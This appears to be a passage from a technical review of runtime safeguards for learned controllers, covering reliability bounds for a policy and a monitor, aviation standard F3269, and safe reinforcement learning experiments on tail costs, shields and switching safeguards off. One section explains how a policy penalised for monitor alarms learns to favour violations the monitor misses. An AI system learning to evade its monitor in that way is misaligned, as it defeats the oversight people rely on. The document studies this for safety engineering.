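This equals μ², the figure for independent failures, only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 10% of inputs each cause 91% of programs to fail, and the other 90% each cause 1% to fail. A program then fails on 10% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 1% of inputs. Instead, both fail on about 8.3%, because they tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

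A policy and a safeguard do different jobs, so each needs its own measure of difficulty. Littlewood and Rushby, drawing on earlier work by Littlewood and Miller, give the probability that both fail as the product of the two average failure rates plus the *covariance* of the two difficulties. The covariance is positive when situations that are hard for one are also hard for the other.

The robot example shows how training can change the covariance. Suppose 80% of episodes contain an obvious hazard and 20% a subtle one, and the safeguard's average miss rate is 15%. Before training, the policy attempts violations in 5% of episodes. If the policy and the safeguard failed independently, 0.75% of episodes would contain a missed violation. The true figure is 0.5%, because the policy fails most often with obvious hazards, where the safeguard is strong. After training, the figure under independence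 would be 0.075%, but the true figure is 0.225%. The covariance has gone from negative to positive because the trained policy fails most often with subtle hazards, where the safeguard is weak.

### A simple checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. Littlewood's interest in the problem came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two protection systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers could plausibly claim that it has no design faults.

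Let pA be the probability that the complex system A fails when the reactor needs to shut down. Let pB be the probability that the simple system B is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one such occasion on which it would fail. The reactor is in danger only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about B and does not depend on the occasion, so it gives no information about whether A will fail this time. The probabilities therefore multiply:

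P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB.

With pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, the bound is one failure in 100,000 occasions.

If this bound applied to the robot, it would solve the problem of the shifting miss rate. Retraining the policy changes pA but not pB, so a tenfold improvement in the policy would make the bound ten times smaller, whatever kinds of violation remained. But pB is the probability that the safeguard is imperfect, not the rate at which it misses violations. A safeguard that misses 5% of collisions is certainly imperfect, so its pB is 1 and the bound is just pA, as if there were no safeguard. A single failure in final testing would also set pB to 1.

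The bound also averages over two possibilities. If pB is 0.01, there is a 99% chance that the checker never fails and a 1% chance that it has a fault. The outcome is the same for every robot in a fleet that uses the same checker.

Faults common to both systems need a separate term. Both may rely on the same sensor, or their designers may have misunderstood the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such faults, which gives approximately

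P(both fail) ≤ C + pA × pB.

They suggest 0.00001 as a plausible, cautious value for C in a well-designed system. In the example above, this doubles the bound to two in 100,000. If engineers then improved pA and pB to 0.0001 each, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000. Further work on either layer would then barely lower the bound unless it also reduced the common faults.

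The probabilities are an assessor's judgements, and the assessor's beliefs about A and B may not be independent. Seeing A fail in testing may make the assessor doubt that the designers understood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby report a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that doesn't assume independence between these beliefs. It multiplies the bounds claimed for pA and pB, and adds the assessor's doubts about each bound. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.0001 can be 85% confident that their product is below one in 100 million.

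For a system that operates continuously under a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby extend the bound to

risk ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + G × P₂).

Here F is the policy's rate of violations, P₁ is the probability that the monitor could ever miss one, and c₁ is the cost of a missed violation. G is the rate of false alarms if the monitor is prone to them, P₂ is the probability that it is, and c₂ is the cost of a false alarm. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of misses and false alarms due to parts that the policy and monitor share, such as a sensor. This formula has the same structure as the one for residual risk, but a probability of imperfection replaces the miss rate.

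The hardest condition to meet is that the monitor must check something it can recognise perfectly. Littlewood and Rushby accept that a program that checks sensor readings against a rule may be perfect. But how well the readings correspond to the real danger varies by situation, so they treat that correspondence as a question of reliability. The bound therefore suits a speed limiter or a fence around a robot arm much better than a pedestrian detector.

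### Designing the two layers together

These results favour a safeguard that uses different sensors from the agent and interprets their data with a different model. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it checks and predicts the risk of relying on that component's output. Such a monitor may catch bad decisions based on good data, but it has no separate evidence when the data are wrong. Separate sensors are not sufficient either, as the simulated car shows, because the crashes that remain after training may still be the ones the safeguard cannot prevent.

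Independence can also conflict with the need to avoid false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this was probably because the fuel computers had better data, so ignoring the simpler unit avoided false alarms. As a result, the backup warning depended on the computers it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

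This is also a reason to use a simple checker that tests the safety requirement itself, such as a minimum distance from people, rather than whether each component meets its own specification, because the robot can drive into someone even when every component does. A simple rule is easier to prove correct, and the policy can still be as complicated as the task requires.

Detecting danger helps only if the fallback works. If a monitor detects 95% of attempted violations and the backup controller can prevent 90% of them, the two may stop as few as 85%, because the 5% that the monitor misses may all be violations the controller could have prevented. Testers therefore have to measure the whole sequence from detection to a safe stop, in situations that the current policy creates, and repeat the measurement after each retraining.

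Penalizing the policy in training for each of the monitor's alarms is risky because the policy can learn to avoid alarms instead of meeting the requirement. Suppose each alarm subtracts 10 points from the policy's reward, and a dangerous shortcut adds 6. If the shortcut is obvious and the monitor detects it 95% of the time, the expected penalty is 9.5 points, so the policy does better to avoid it. If the shortcut is subtle and detected only 45% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 4.5 points, and the policy gains 1.5 points by taking it. Training then rewards the violations that the monitor misses most often.

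Constrained training does not necessarily correct this, because the algorithm stops raising the penalty once alarms are within budget. Ignoring false alarms, a limit of 0.5% on alarms would allow subtle violations in 1.1% of episodes, and the safeguard would miss the violations in about 0.6% of episodes. Terrosi and colleagues ask, but did not test, whether training on a monitor's alerts would worsen the loss of effectiveness they observed. A cautious designer can base the training constraint on actual collisions in a simulator, where the true positions of people are known, and keep at least one independent detector out of training to evaluate the result. Separately, if a safeguard blocks actions during training, the agent may come to rely on it.

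### How aviation divides the burden of proof

An aviation standard known as F3269 turns much of this reasoning into design requirements. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) comes from ASTM International, a standards organisation, and applies mainly to unmanned aircraft. It lets designers use a *complex function*, such as a learned autopilot, that has not gone through the usual aviation assurance process. In return, they must provide strong evidence for everything that surrounds it:

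- An input manager checks that sensor data are valid and consistent.
- A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour, or both.
- A switch determines which function controls the aircraft.
- One or more recovery functions take over when the monitor detects a problem.

The consequences of a failure in the complex function determine how much assurance these parts need. Littlewood and Rushby cite a similar division in other aircraft guidelines, which allow a system that needs the highest level of assurance, A, to combine a main function developed to level C with a monitor developed to level A.

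ASTM's example is a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. The US Air Force has installed a version of it on F-16 fighters. The unassured function is the human pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The pilot flies until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then performs a recovery manoeuvre and returns control when the path is clear.

Under the standard, a system has coverage only in conditions where designers can assure both that a monitor detects misbehaviour and that a recovery function keeps the aircraft safe. Designers must restrict the system's use to those conditions. They must also allow for all delays between the sensor reading and the completed recovery, and set the monitor to act before the aircraft reaches its safety limit. ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate, prevent rapid switching back and forth,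 and not use the safeguard as a substitute for good design of the complex function. The last recommendation supports having both layers even where the case for safety rests mainly on the safeguard.

One advertised benefit is that manufacturers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This holds if the monitor and recovery function work everywhere within the stated coverage, because then it doesn't matter which dangerous situations a new policy creates there. If the evidence shows only that the safeguard stopped 95% of the old policy's violations, the manufacturer has to test the upgraded policy and the safeguard together again. The safeguard may be less effective with the new policy, as happened with the simulated car when its driver improved.

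## Simulation experiments: constrained training measured episode by episode

To estimate the risk that remains with a safeguard in place, engineers need to know how often a policy still attempts violations after constrained training and how bad they are. Most measurements come from simulation, and until recently researchers usually reported only an average over episodes.

### What the standard benchmarks report

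The usual test tasks go back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). A simulated robot has to cross a floor with hazards on it to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box. It incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone or touching a moving obstacle. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a new random layout. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced these tasks. It set a cost budget of 25 and measured average reward per episode, average cost per episode, and average cost per step over the whole of training. These averages don't show how much the cost varies between episodes.

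On average, constrained training reduced budget overruns but also reduced reward. Across 18 tasks, Ray and colleagues added the Lagrangian method's adjustable penalty to PPO, a common learning algorithm. The average overrun fell to about 3% of its level under unconstrained PPO, and the reward fell to 24%. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) kept 78% of the reward but also 59% of the overrun, and it exceeded the budget on nearly every task. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's overruns to approximation errors. They had also left out the failure predictor that Achiam and others used in 2017 to give CPO a margin of safety.

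Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended these tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium*, keeping the budget of 25 and reporting average cost as a multiple of it. They tested eight constrained algorithms on 20 single-robot navigation tasks, and average cost exceeded the budget in more than half of the 160 combinations of algorithm and task. On six tasks in which a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, average cost exceeded the budget in only four of 48 combinations. Results also fluctuated more on the navigation tasks, which Ji and colleagues link to the greater randomness of those tasks.

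### The worst tenth of episodes

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the cost of individual episodes. They trained policies with five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, again with a budget of 25. They then ran each trained policy for 100 new episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs. They call a policy *tail-safe* if this average, the CVaR at the 10% level, is at most 25.

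In PointGoal1, the robot drives to a series of goals and avoids danger zones. PointGoal2 adds more danger zones and some fragile objects. In PointButton1, the robot has to press the correct button while obstacles move around it. Three of the algorithms (SAC-Lag, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag) combine an ordinary learning algorithm with the Lagrangian method. FOCOPS is related to CPO.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% |
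|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lag | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lag | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lag | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

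Costs in the worst tenth of episodes were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, and no combination was tail-safe. Only CPO on PointGoal1 met the limit on average cost, with an average of 19, but its tail cost was 139 and it earned about a ninth of the best policies' reward.

CPO and TRPO-Lag had different problems. For CPO, the worst tenth of episodes accounted for 13.9 of the 19 points of average cost, and the other episodes cost less than 6 on average. Most episodes were safe and a few were very bad, which is the danger identified in theory. For TRPO-Lag on PointGoal1, episodes outside the worst tenth still cost about 40 on average, so the typical episode exceeded the budget. A tail constraint addresses CPO's problem, but TRPO-Lag did not meet even the ordinary constraint on average cost.

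That failure needs explaining, because Ji and colleagues found an average cost of about 23 for the same algorithm on the same task. Shorter training may be one reason. Tetteh and Fleming trained for a million steps, whereas Ray and colleagues trained the same kind of robot for ten million. Tetteh and Fleming also tested each policy with its randomness switched off, so that it always took its average action. A policy that learned to meet its limit with random variation in its actions may not meet it without. The table is therefore good evidence that an average can hide a severe tail, but weaker evidence about how well these algorithms perform after full training.

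### Four stronger constraints

Tetteh and Fleming next tried to bring the tail within budget by changing the constraint. They made 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1, using four kinds of method:

- In 13 runs, the algorithm learned to predict whether a violation was coming. In most of these variants it could then pursue reward where the prediction was favourable and concentrate on safety elsewhere.
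- In four runs, the policy could observe its remaining budget, as in Sauté.
- In 12 runs, the penalty on cost rose and fell with the worst of the last ten training episodes, or with their average plus a multiple of their spread, instead of the plain average.
- In nine runs, the algorithm predicted a whole distribution of future costs for each action and penalised actions whose worst outcomes were expensive.

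All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost increased, the reward fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the two kinds of method tested there earned almost no reward at any setting, and their worst tenth of episodes had an average cost between 200 and 420.

The danger zones in PointGoal1 do not move, so a robot that stood still on safe ground would earn no reward and have a cost of zero. A policy that earns nothing and still has a tail of 130 is less safe than that robot and earns no more, so a tradeoff between safety and reward does not explain the result. Training had not found even this trivial safe policy. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the danger zones may lie where the robot has to go, so that a penalty on cost also discourages useful movement, but they did not isolate the cause.

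The comparison is also limited because each configuration was trained only once. Only 17 policies, including one trained without a constraint, were run on the full set of 100 test episodes, and the others have only training logs. In the method that used the worst of the last ten episodes, the penalty depended on a single episode at a time, which is a very noisy signal.

### Running under a speed limit

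The same constraint was much easier to meet on four locomotion tasks. In these a simulated legged robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 at each step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming used an algorithm they call OQ-SAC. While it gathers experience, it nudges the robot towards actions that might plausibly turn out both rewarding and cheap. The policy itself learns from a penalty on the worst part of the predicted cost. They compared it with two Lagrangian methods, of which SAC-Lag is the closer relative:

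| Task | OQ-SAC: reward | OQ-SAC: worst 10% | SAC-Lag: reward | SAC-Lag: worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

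OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on the first three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the fifth had a tail of 28.3. On the four navigation tasks in the lower half of the table, neither algorithm was tail-safe, nor was PPO-Lag. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC's average cost of 20 was within budget, but its tail was ten times that average.

OQ-SAC still produced tail-safe policies on the locomotion tasks HalfCheetah and Hopper when Tetteh and Fleming removed either of its two main components. An ordinary limit on average cost could also be enough if they set it below the real budget. With a training limit of 10, SAC-Lag produced a tail-safe policy on HalfCheetah, though its reward was only 1,693. With a limit of 5, both Lagrangian methods produced tail-safe policies on Hopper. These results come from single training runs, but they support the simple precaution of training with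 a margin, at least on tasks of this kind.

### Why some tails came under control

According to Tetteh and Fleming, the tail could be controlled where a policy could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and well rewarded. In 200 test episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every episode on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d, and the typical safe episode earned more than 2,900 points. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high reward, but they made up only 7% of all episodes.

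This fits how the tasks work. A running robot can satisfy the constraint in every episode by holding a speed just below the limit, but a robot that faces a new layout each episode has no single behavior that is always safe.

Finding frequent, well-rewarded safe episodes wherever the tail is under control does little to explain what made control possible, because the pattern nearly follows from the result itself. A tail-safe policy can exceed the budget in at most a tenth of episodes, so its safe episodes must be common. If average reward is also high, many of those safe episodes will normally have earned a good deal. Tetteh and Fleming present the pattern as an association, neither necessary nor sufficient. They also point out that every task with a controlled tail was a locomotion task and every task without one was a navigation task, so any other difference between the two groups could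 be responsible.

They tried once to separate the two, by varying the number of danger zones in PointGoal1. With one zone, 90% of episodes were within budget and earned about 28 points, but the worst tenth still averaged 40.9. With two zones, 94% of episodes were within budget but, oddly, there was almost no reward, and the worst tenth averaged 116.2. That average rose to 176.9 with eight zones and 397.2 with sixteen. The worst tenth averaged over budget in every setting, but each setting had only one training run, so the trend is suggestive at best. The one-zone result does show that a policy can keep 90% of episodes safe and well rewarded while its worst tenth still averages over budget.

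Each tail figure is also based on ten episodes. Suppose 2% of a policy's episodes cost 500 and the rest cost nothing. Its true CVaR at the 10% level is 100, but about 13% of 100-episode tests would contain no bad episode and give an estimate of zero. This kind of error could make a dangerous policy look safe, but it is unlikely to explain why the tail figures for all nine combinations in the first table were more than four times the budget.

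### Tails close to the budget on similar tasks

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, had more success with navigation. It introduced ORAC, which Tetteh and Fleming later adapted into OQ-SAC. The 2025 paper started from the premise that an algorithm that avoids risk may explore too little to find the safe way of doing a task.

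An experiment in a small maze shows this. A short path to the goal normally costs 2, but it costs 20 in the 15% of episodes when a guard the agent cannot see is there. A longer path always costs 4. The short path's average cost is 4.7, which is within the limit of 5. An algorithm that constrained only the average chose the short path in all ten training runs, so about one episode in seven cost four times the limit. WCSAC, an existing algorithm that constrains the tail, found the long path in six of ten runs, and ORAC found it in all ten. The long path was harder to learn when the guard appeared in only 10% of episodes, with WCSAC finding it in three runs and ORAC in eight.

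McCarthy and colleagues then used versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with episodes of 400 steps and a budget of 10, the same per-step budget as 25 over 1,000 steps. They trained each algorithm ten times, for five million steps each time, and tested each policy for 100 episodes. On PointGoal1, the algorithm that constrained only the average cost had an average cost of 15.5 overall and 31.0 in its worst quarter of episodes. ORAC's worst quarter averaged 10.0, which matched the budget, and its reward was only about 7% lower. On the harder PointButton1, ORAC's worst quarter averaged 12.7, slightly over budget.

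The average over the worst quarter is a milder test than the average over the worst tenth, but it sets an upper limit on the latter. If the worst quarter averages 10.0, the worst tenth can average at most 25, or 2.5 times the budget. For PointButton1 the limit is about 3.2 times the budget. Both limits are well below every figure in Tetteh and Fleming's first table, so good control of the tail is possible in navigation tasks with random layouts. The shorter episodes, the coarser time steps in the simulator and the longer training may all have contributed, but nobody has yet tested which matters.

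In a third test, on a building's energy use, the agent had to keep the indoor temperature comfortable through random power cuts, which it could prepare for but not prevent. ORAC also kept the worst 5% of episodes within the limit here, at 703 against 720. The trade-off was large here, with a penalty measure of electricity demand more than twice as high as under the algorithm that constrained only the average.

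A constraint on the tail of total episode costs still allows a very high cost at a single step if costs are low in the rest of the episode. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the highest cost at any step. They prove that the Lagrangian method can fail to find the best policy under such a limit, even in a problem with two states, and they use a different objective that permits a small overrun. In an environment with random outcomes, their constraint applies to an averaged form of the peak, so it does not guarantee that every episode stays within the limit.

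### Constrained policies in changed conditions

All of these tests used conditions from the same simulator as the training. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) instead tested policies on patients who were not included in training. They applied eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms to simulated diabetes management, covering three types of diabetes and three age groups. Policies that had satisfied their constraints in training frequently violated the safety requirements on the new patients.

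Changes in the physics have a similar effect. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that methods that do not adapt failed when physical parameters moved outside their training range, while a method that included a runtime shield held up better. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instead train against the worst physics within a set range, which does not protect against physics outside it. They report that their policies stayed safe under disturbance in simulation.

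*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with a policy trained under the wrong physics and continues training it, with precautions, under the right physics. The experiments track the largest cumulative cost at any time in this second phase. This maximum is a stricter measure than an average, in which safe results can offset unsafe ones. The method transferred safely in the simulated tasks. On real hardware, the policy ended with about twice the original policy's reward and satisfied its constraint throughout.

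Faulty observations are a separate problem, because the environment behaves as expected but the policy receives incorrect information about it. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) showed that even optimal solutions to constrained problems are vulnerable when an adversary disturbs what the agent observes. This is plausible because the best policy under a constraint often operates right at the limit, with no margin for error. Random sensor noise is far more common than deliberate interference, though it should be less harmful.

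### What a simulated test can detect

Simulation works well for counting violations that happen often and hurt nobody. In Safety Gym, a robot can enter a danger zone a hundred times in one episode, so even 100 episodes reveal a lot about its behavior. Tetteh and Fleming could also see when the cost arose. In the highest-cost navigation episodes, it built up over long stretches rather than in one moment.

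*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which a policy for a legged robot with an arm ran through 5,000 simulated episodes without violating any hard constraint. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 0.06%, or about one violation in 1,700 episodes. The researchers deliberately chose easy terrain to test the constraints rather than the robot's ability to cope with rough ground, so the figure applies only to easy terrain.

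Measuring rare catastrophes takes far more episodes than measuring frequent violations. Tetteh and Fleming averaged the worst 10% of episodes, which gave them ten cases. To get ten cases from the worst 0.1%, a tester would need 10,000 episodes. At 1,000 steps each, that is ten times as many steps as the two used for training. A simulator can run that many episodes, but they would contain only the hazards its designers had put in. Ray and colleagues describe their tasks as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them, and Ji and colleagues warn that results may not transfer to complex real applications. The cost signal is also crude, because by default a light touch and a full-speed collision both count as 1. A tail of 139 on PointGoal1 therefore means that the robot spent about 139 steps in danger zones, but it doesn't show how often a real robot would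 injure someone.

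## Simulation experiments: adding and removing the runtime safeguard

In most of the navigation tests described above, constrained training left the policy over budget, so a runtime safeguard would have had many unsafe actions to block. To measure how many it blocks, researchers can test similar agents with constrained training alone, the safeguard alone, and both. They can also take an agent that trained with a safeguard and switch the safeguard off. If the agent then becomes dangerous, it had learned to do the task but relied on the safeguard to stay safe.

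### Robots whose physics change without warning

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* compares a safer training method, a shield, and the two together. The experiments use two simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium, a simple point robot and a car. Each robot has four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object, and driving in a circle inside a boundary. At the start of every episode, the simulator multiplies gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors. A robot with little friction slides farther when it brakes, so an action that was safe in the last episode may now end in a danger zone.

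Constrained training performs poorly under such changes, even when the agent receives the true factors as input. The researchers trained six constrained algorithms with this input, under both fixed and varying physics. With the point robot, varying the physics more than doubled total cost over training, from 18.0 to 38.4, and reduced total reward from 25.9 to 16.5.

Their own training method starts from RCPO, a Lagrangian algorithm, with a cost limit of zero. It adds a safety score to the estimated value of each action:

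score = −(expected future cost from actions close to this one) / (expected future cost from all actions).

The algorithm weights each action's cost by how likely the policy is to choose it, so the score is roughly the share of the expected cost that comes from this part of the policy's behaviour. The score always lies between −1 and 0, whereas the size of an ordinary cost penalty can vary widely between tasks. Policies that never cause a violation have scores of zero throughout, so the extra term doesn't change which of these policies is best.

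When a policy is imperfect, the score can favour the action with the higher expected cost. Suppose the robot can pass a danger zone closely, at an expected future cost of 8, or widely, at an expected cost of 2. If it passes closely 10% of the time, close passes contribute 0.8 to an average cost of 2.6 and score −0.31. Wide passes contribute the other 1.8 and score −0.69. Because the robot seldom chooses the close pass, that pass gets the better score even though its expected cost is four times as high. The researchers describe this as encouragement to try under-explored actions. RCPO's own penalty still pushes the robot towards the wide pass.

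### A shield that estimates the current physics

The shield has to work out how the robot handles while the robot is moving. Before training the policy, the researchers fitted a small set of neural networks to 1,000 recorded episodes. In operation, the shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of these networks' outputs, with the weights that best fit the movements it has just observed. The policy receives the weights too, as a summary of the current physics. At each step, the shield works as follows:

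1. If the robot is too far from every hazard to reach one in a single step, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, the shield draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the result of each.
3. It subtracts a margin for prediction error from the predicted distance to the nearest hazard, and rejects any candidate that comes too close.
4. It picks at random from the safest of the remaining candidates. If none remains, it uses the least dangerous one.

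The margin comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. With 100 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, the basic version takes the 99th smallest error as the limit. This is valid only if the errors were equally likely to occur in any order. That is not true for a moving robot, so the shield uses a version that keeps adjusting the limit. The shield does not apply this limit during the first 100 steps of each episode, while it is still collecting errors.

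The design has two weaknesses. The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors grow with each step. A robot can therefore pass the check while moving too fast to avoid a violation a moment later, like the delivery robot that obeyed its half-metre rule until it was too late to brake. The shield also has no backup controller, so it can choose only among actions that the policy might have taken anyway. If the policy almost never brakes, the candidates may not include braking. Safer training could therefore improve the shield by giving it better candidates.

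The researchers prove a bound on the long-run share of steps that contain a violation. If the limit on prediction error holds at each step with probability at least 1 − δ, that share is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. They set δ to 0.02. The bound is then 2% if a safe action is always available, and about 12% if ε is 0.1. But the theorem states only that some value of ε exists, and with ε = 1 the bound is 100%, which any policy satisfies.

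Even the best case allows 20 violations in a 1,000-step episode (2%), close to the usual Safety Gym budget of 25. RCPO without a shield already had a violation rate below 2% on five of the eight tasks, so any benefit from the shield has to be shown by experiment.

### What each layer added

During training, the random factors ranged from 0.3 to 1.7. For the final tests, the researchers drew them from outside that range (0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5) and added two more hazards to every task except circling. They trained each kind of agent three times, for two million steps, and tested each trained agent for 100 episodes.

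They report that the combination gave the best balance of reward and safety, both in training and under the unfamiliar physics. Either layer alone also did well, but less consistently. Constrained Policy Optimization and Sauté also kept violations low under the unfamiliar physics, but achieved lower reward. The combination also did better than plain RCPO in a further test with a running robot, 14 hidden factors and a tighter speed limit.

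Late in training, agents with both constrained training and the runtime safeguard still had violations in 0.5% to 2.7% of steps, depending on the task and settings, even though their cost limit was zero.

The paper's detailed tables are also less favourable than its summary. They give results for eight tasks, each with four numbers of candidate actions, for 32 comparisons. The combination had a lower violation rate than plain RCPO in 19 and a higher rate in 13.

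The researchers repeated the experiment with PPO-Lag as the starting algorithm. The next table gives the percentage of steps with a violation late in training. The last column gives the range across the four settings for the number of candidate actions.

| Task | PPO-Lag | With safer training | With safer training and shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 3.35 | 2.79 | 2.60–2.86 |
| Point-Button | 2.94 | 2.44 | 2.67–3.12 |
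| Point-Push | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.82–1.27 |
| Point-Circle | 13.38 | 2.15 | 2.03–4.25 |
| Car-Goal | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.43–3.79 |
| Car-Button | 3.58 | 3.78 | 2.64–3.35 |
| Car-Push | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.01–1.48 |
| Car-Circle | 2.57 | 1.74 | 0.93–1.49 |

Safer training lowered the average violation rate over the eight tasks from 3.9% to 2.3%, but 84% of that improvement came from Point-Circle. With the shield added, the average was between 2.1% and 2.6%, depending on the setting. The shield reduced violations at every setting on Car-Button and Car-Circle and increased them at every setting on Point-Button, Point-Push and Car-Push. With only three runs per entry, many of these differences may be due to chance. The plain PPO-Lag agents also had an advantage, because they received the true physical factors while the others had to infer them.

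The shield can increase violations because it acts on predictions that may be wrong. The researchers blame prediction errors for the fact that more candidates did not consistently help. With 50 candidates, the one with the highest safety score may rank first because of a prediction error. Better prediction does seem to help, since their predictor led to fewer violations and higher rewards than one based on a transformer, another kind of neural network.

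The shield ran its full check in 7% to 29% of steps, which made episodes take 5% to 45% longer to run. The share of steps checked measures how often the robot was near a hazard, including times when the policy's own action would have been safe. It doesn't measure the shield's miss rate, which would require counting the violations the policy would have caused at those moments.

The agents with a shield also had it on during training, and the agents with safer training alone were separate agents. The comparison therefore does not show how an agent trained with both layers would behave if its shield failed.

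### Switching the safeguard off

To find out whether agents come to depend on a safeguard, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents and tested each with its safeguard on and off. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and up to five training recipes:

- no safeguard and no penalty
- no safeguard, but a penalty for each violation
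- a safeguard and no penalty
- a safeguard and a penalty for each intervention
- a safeguard, with the algorithm learning from the action that the safeguard carried out instead of the one the agent proposed

In the main task, a small spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Its speed limit falls as it approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. The task has two-dimensional and three-dimensional versions.

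Hamilton and colleagues tried four safeguards. Two switch to a backup controller, and two are barrier filters, which adjust the agent's action gradually. In each pair, one relies on a safe set defined in advance, and the other simulates the backup controller to see whether it could keep the craft safe.

The PPO agents that depended most clearly on the safeguard were trained with the simulating switch in two dimensions, without a penalty for interventions. They docked in 92% of episodes with the safeguard on and 34% with it off. Without it, they exceeded the speed limit in 84% of all steps. Agents penalised for each intervention did somewhat better than these without the safeguard, but their success rate still fell from 73% with it on to 46% with it off. In three dimensions, however, penalised agents docked in 89% of episodes with the safeguard on and 92% with it off.

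Docking rates can hide an agent's dependence on the safeguard, because a craft can break the speed limit for most of the journey and still slow down in time to dock. Unpenalised agents that trained in two dimensions with the other switching safeguard docked in 85% of episodes with it on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke the speed limit in 155 steps per episode, about two-thirds of the total.

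The following table covers all the penalised PPO agents. "Known" marks safeguards that use a safe set defined in advance, and "simulated" marks those that simulate the backup controller.

| Task and safeguard | Interventions per episode | Docked, safeguard on | Docked, safeguard off | Violations per episode, safeguard off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, switching, known | 1.1 | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| 2D, switching, simulated | 108 | 73% | 46% | 148 |
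| 2D, barrier, known | 199 | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| 2D, barrier, simulated | 205 | 95% | 77% | 156 |
| 3D, switching, known | 0 | 94% | 93% | 1.0 |
| 3D, switching, simulated | 0.001 | 89% | 92% | 1.2 |
| 3D, barrier, known | 65 | 89% | 89% | 6.0 |
| 3D, barrier, simulated | 727 | 3% | 0% | 78 |

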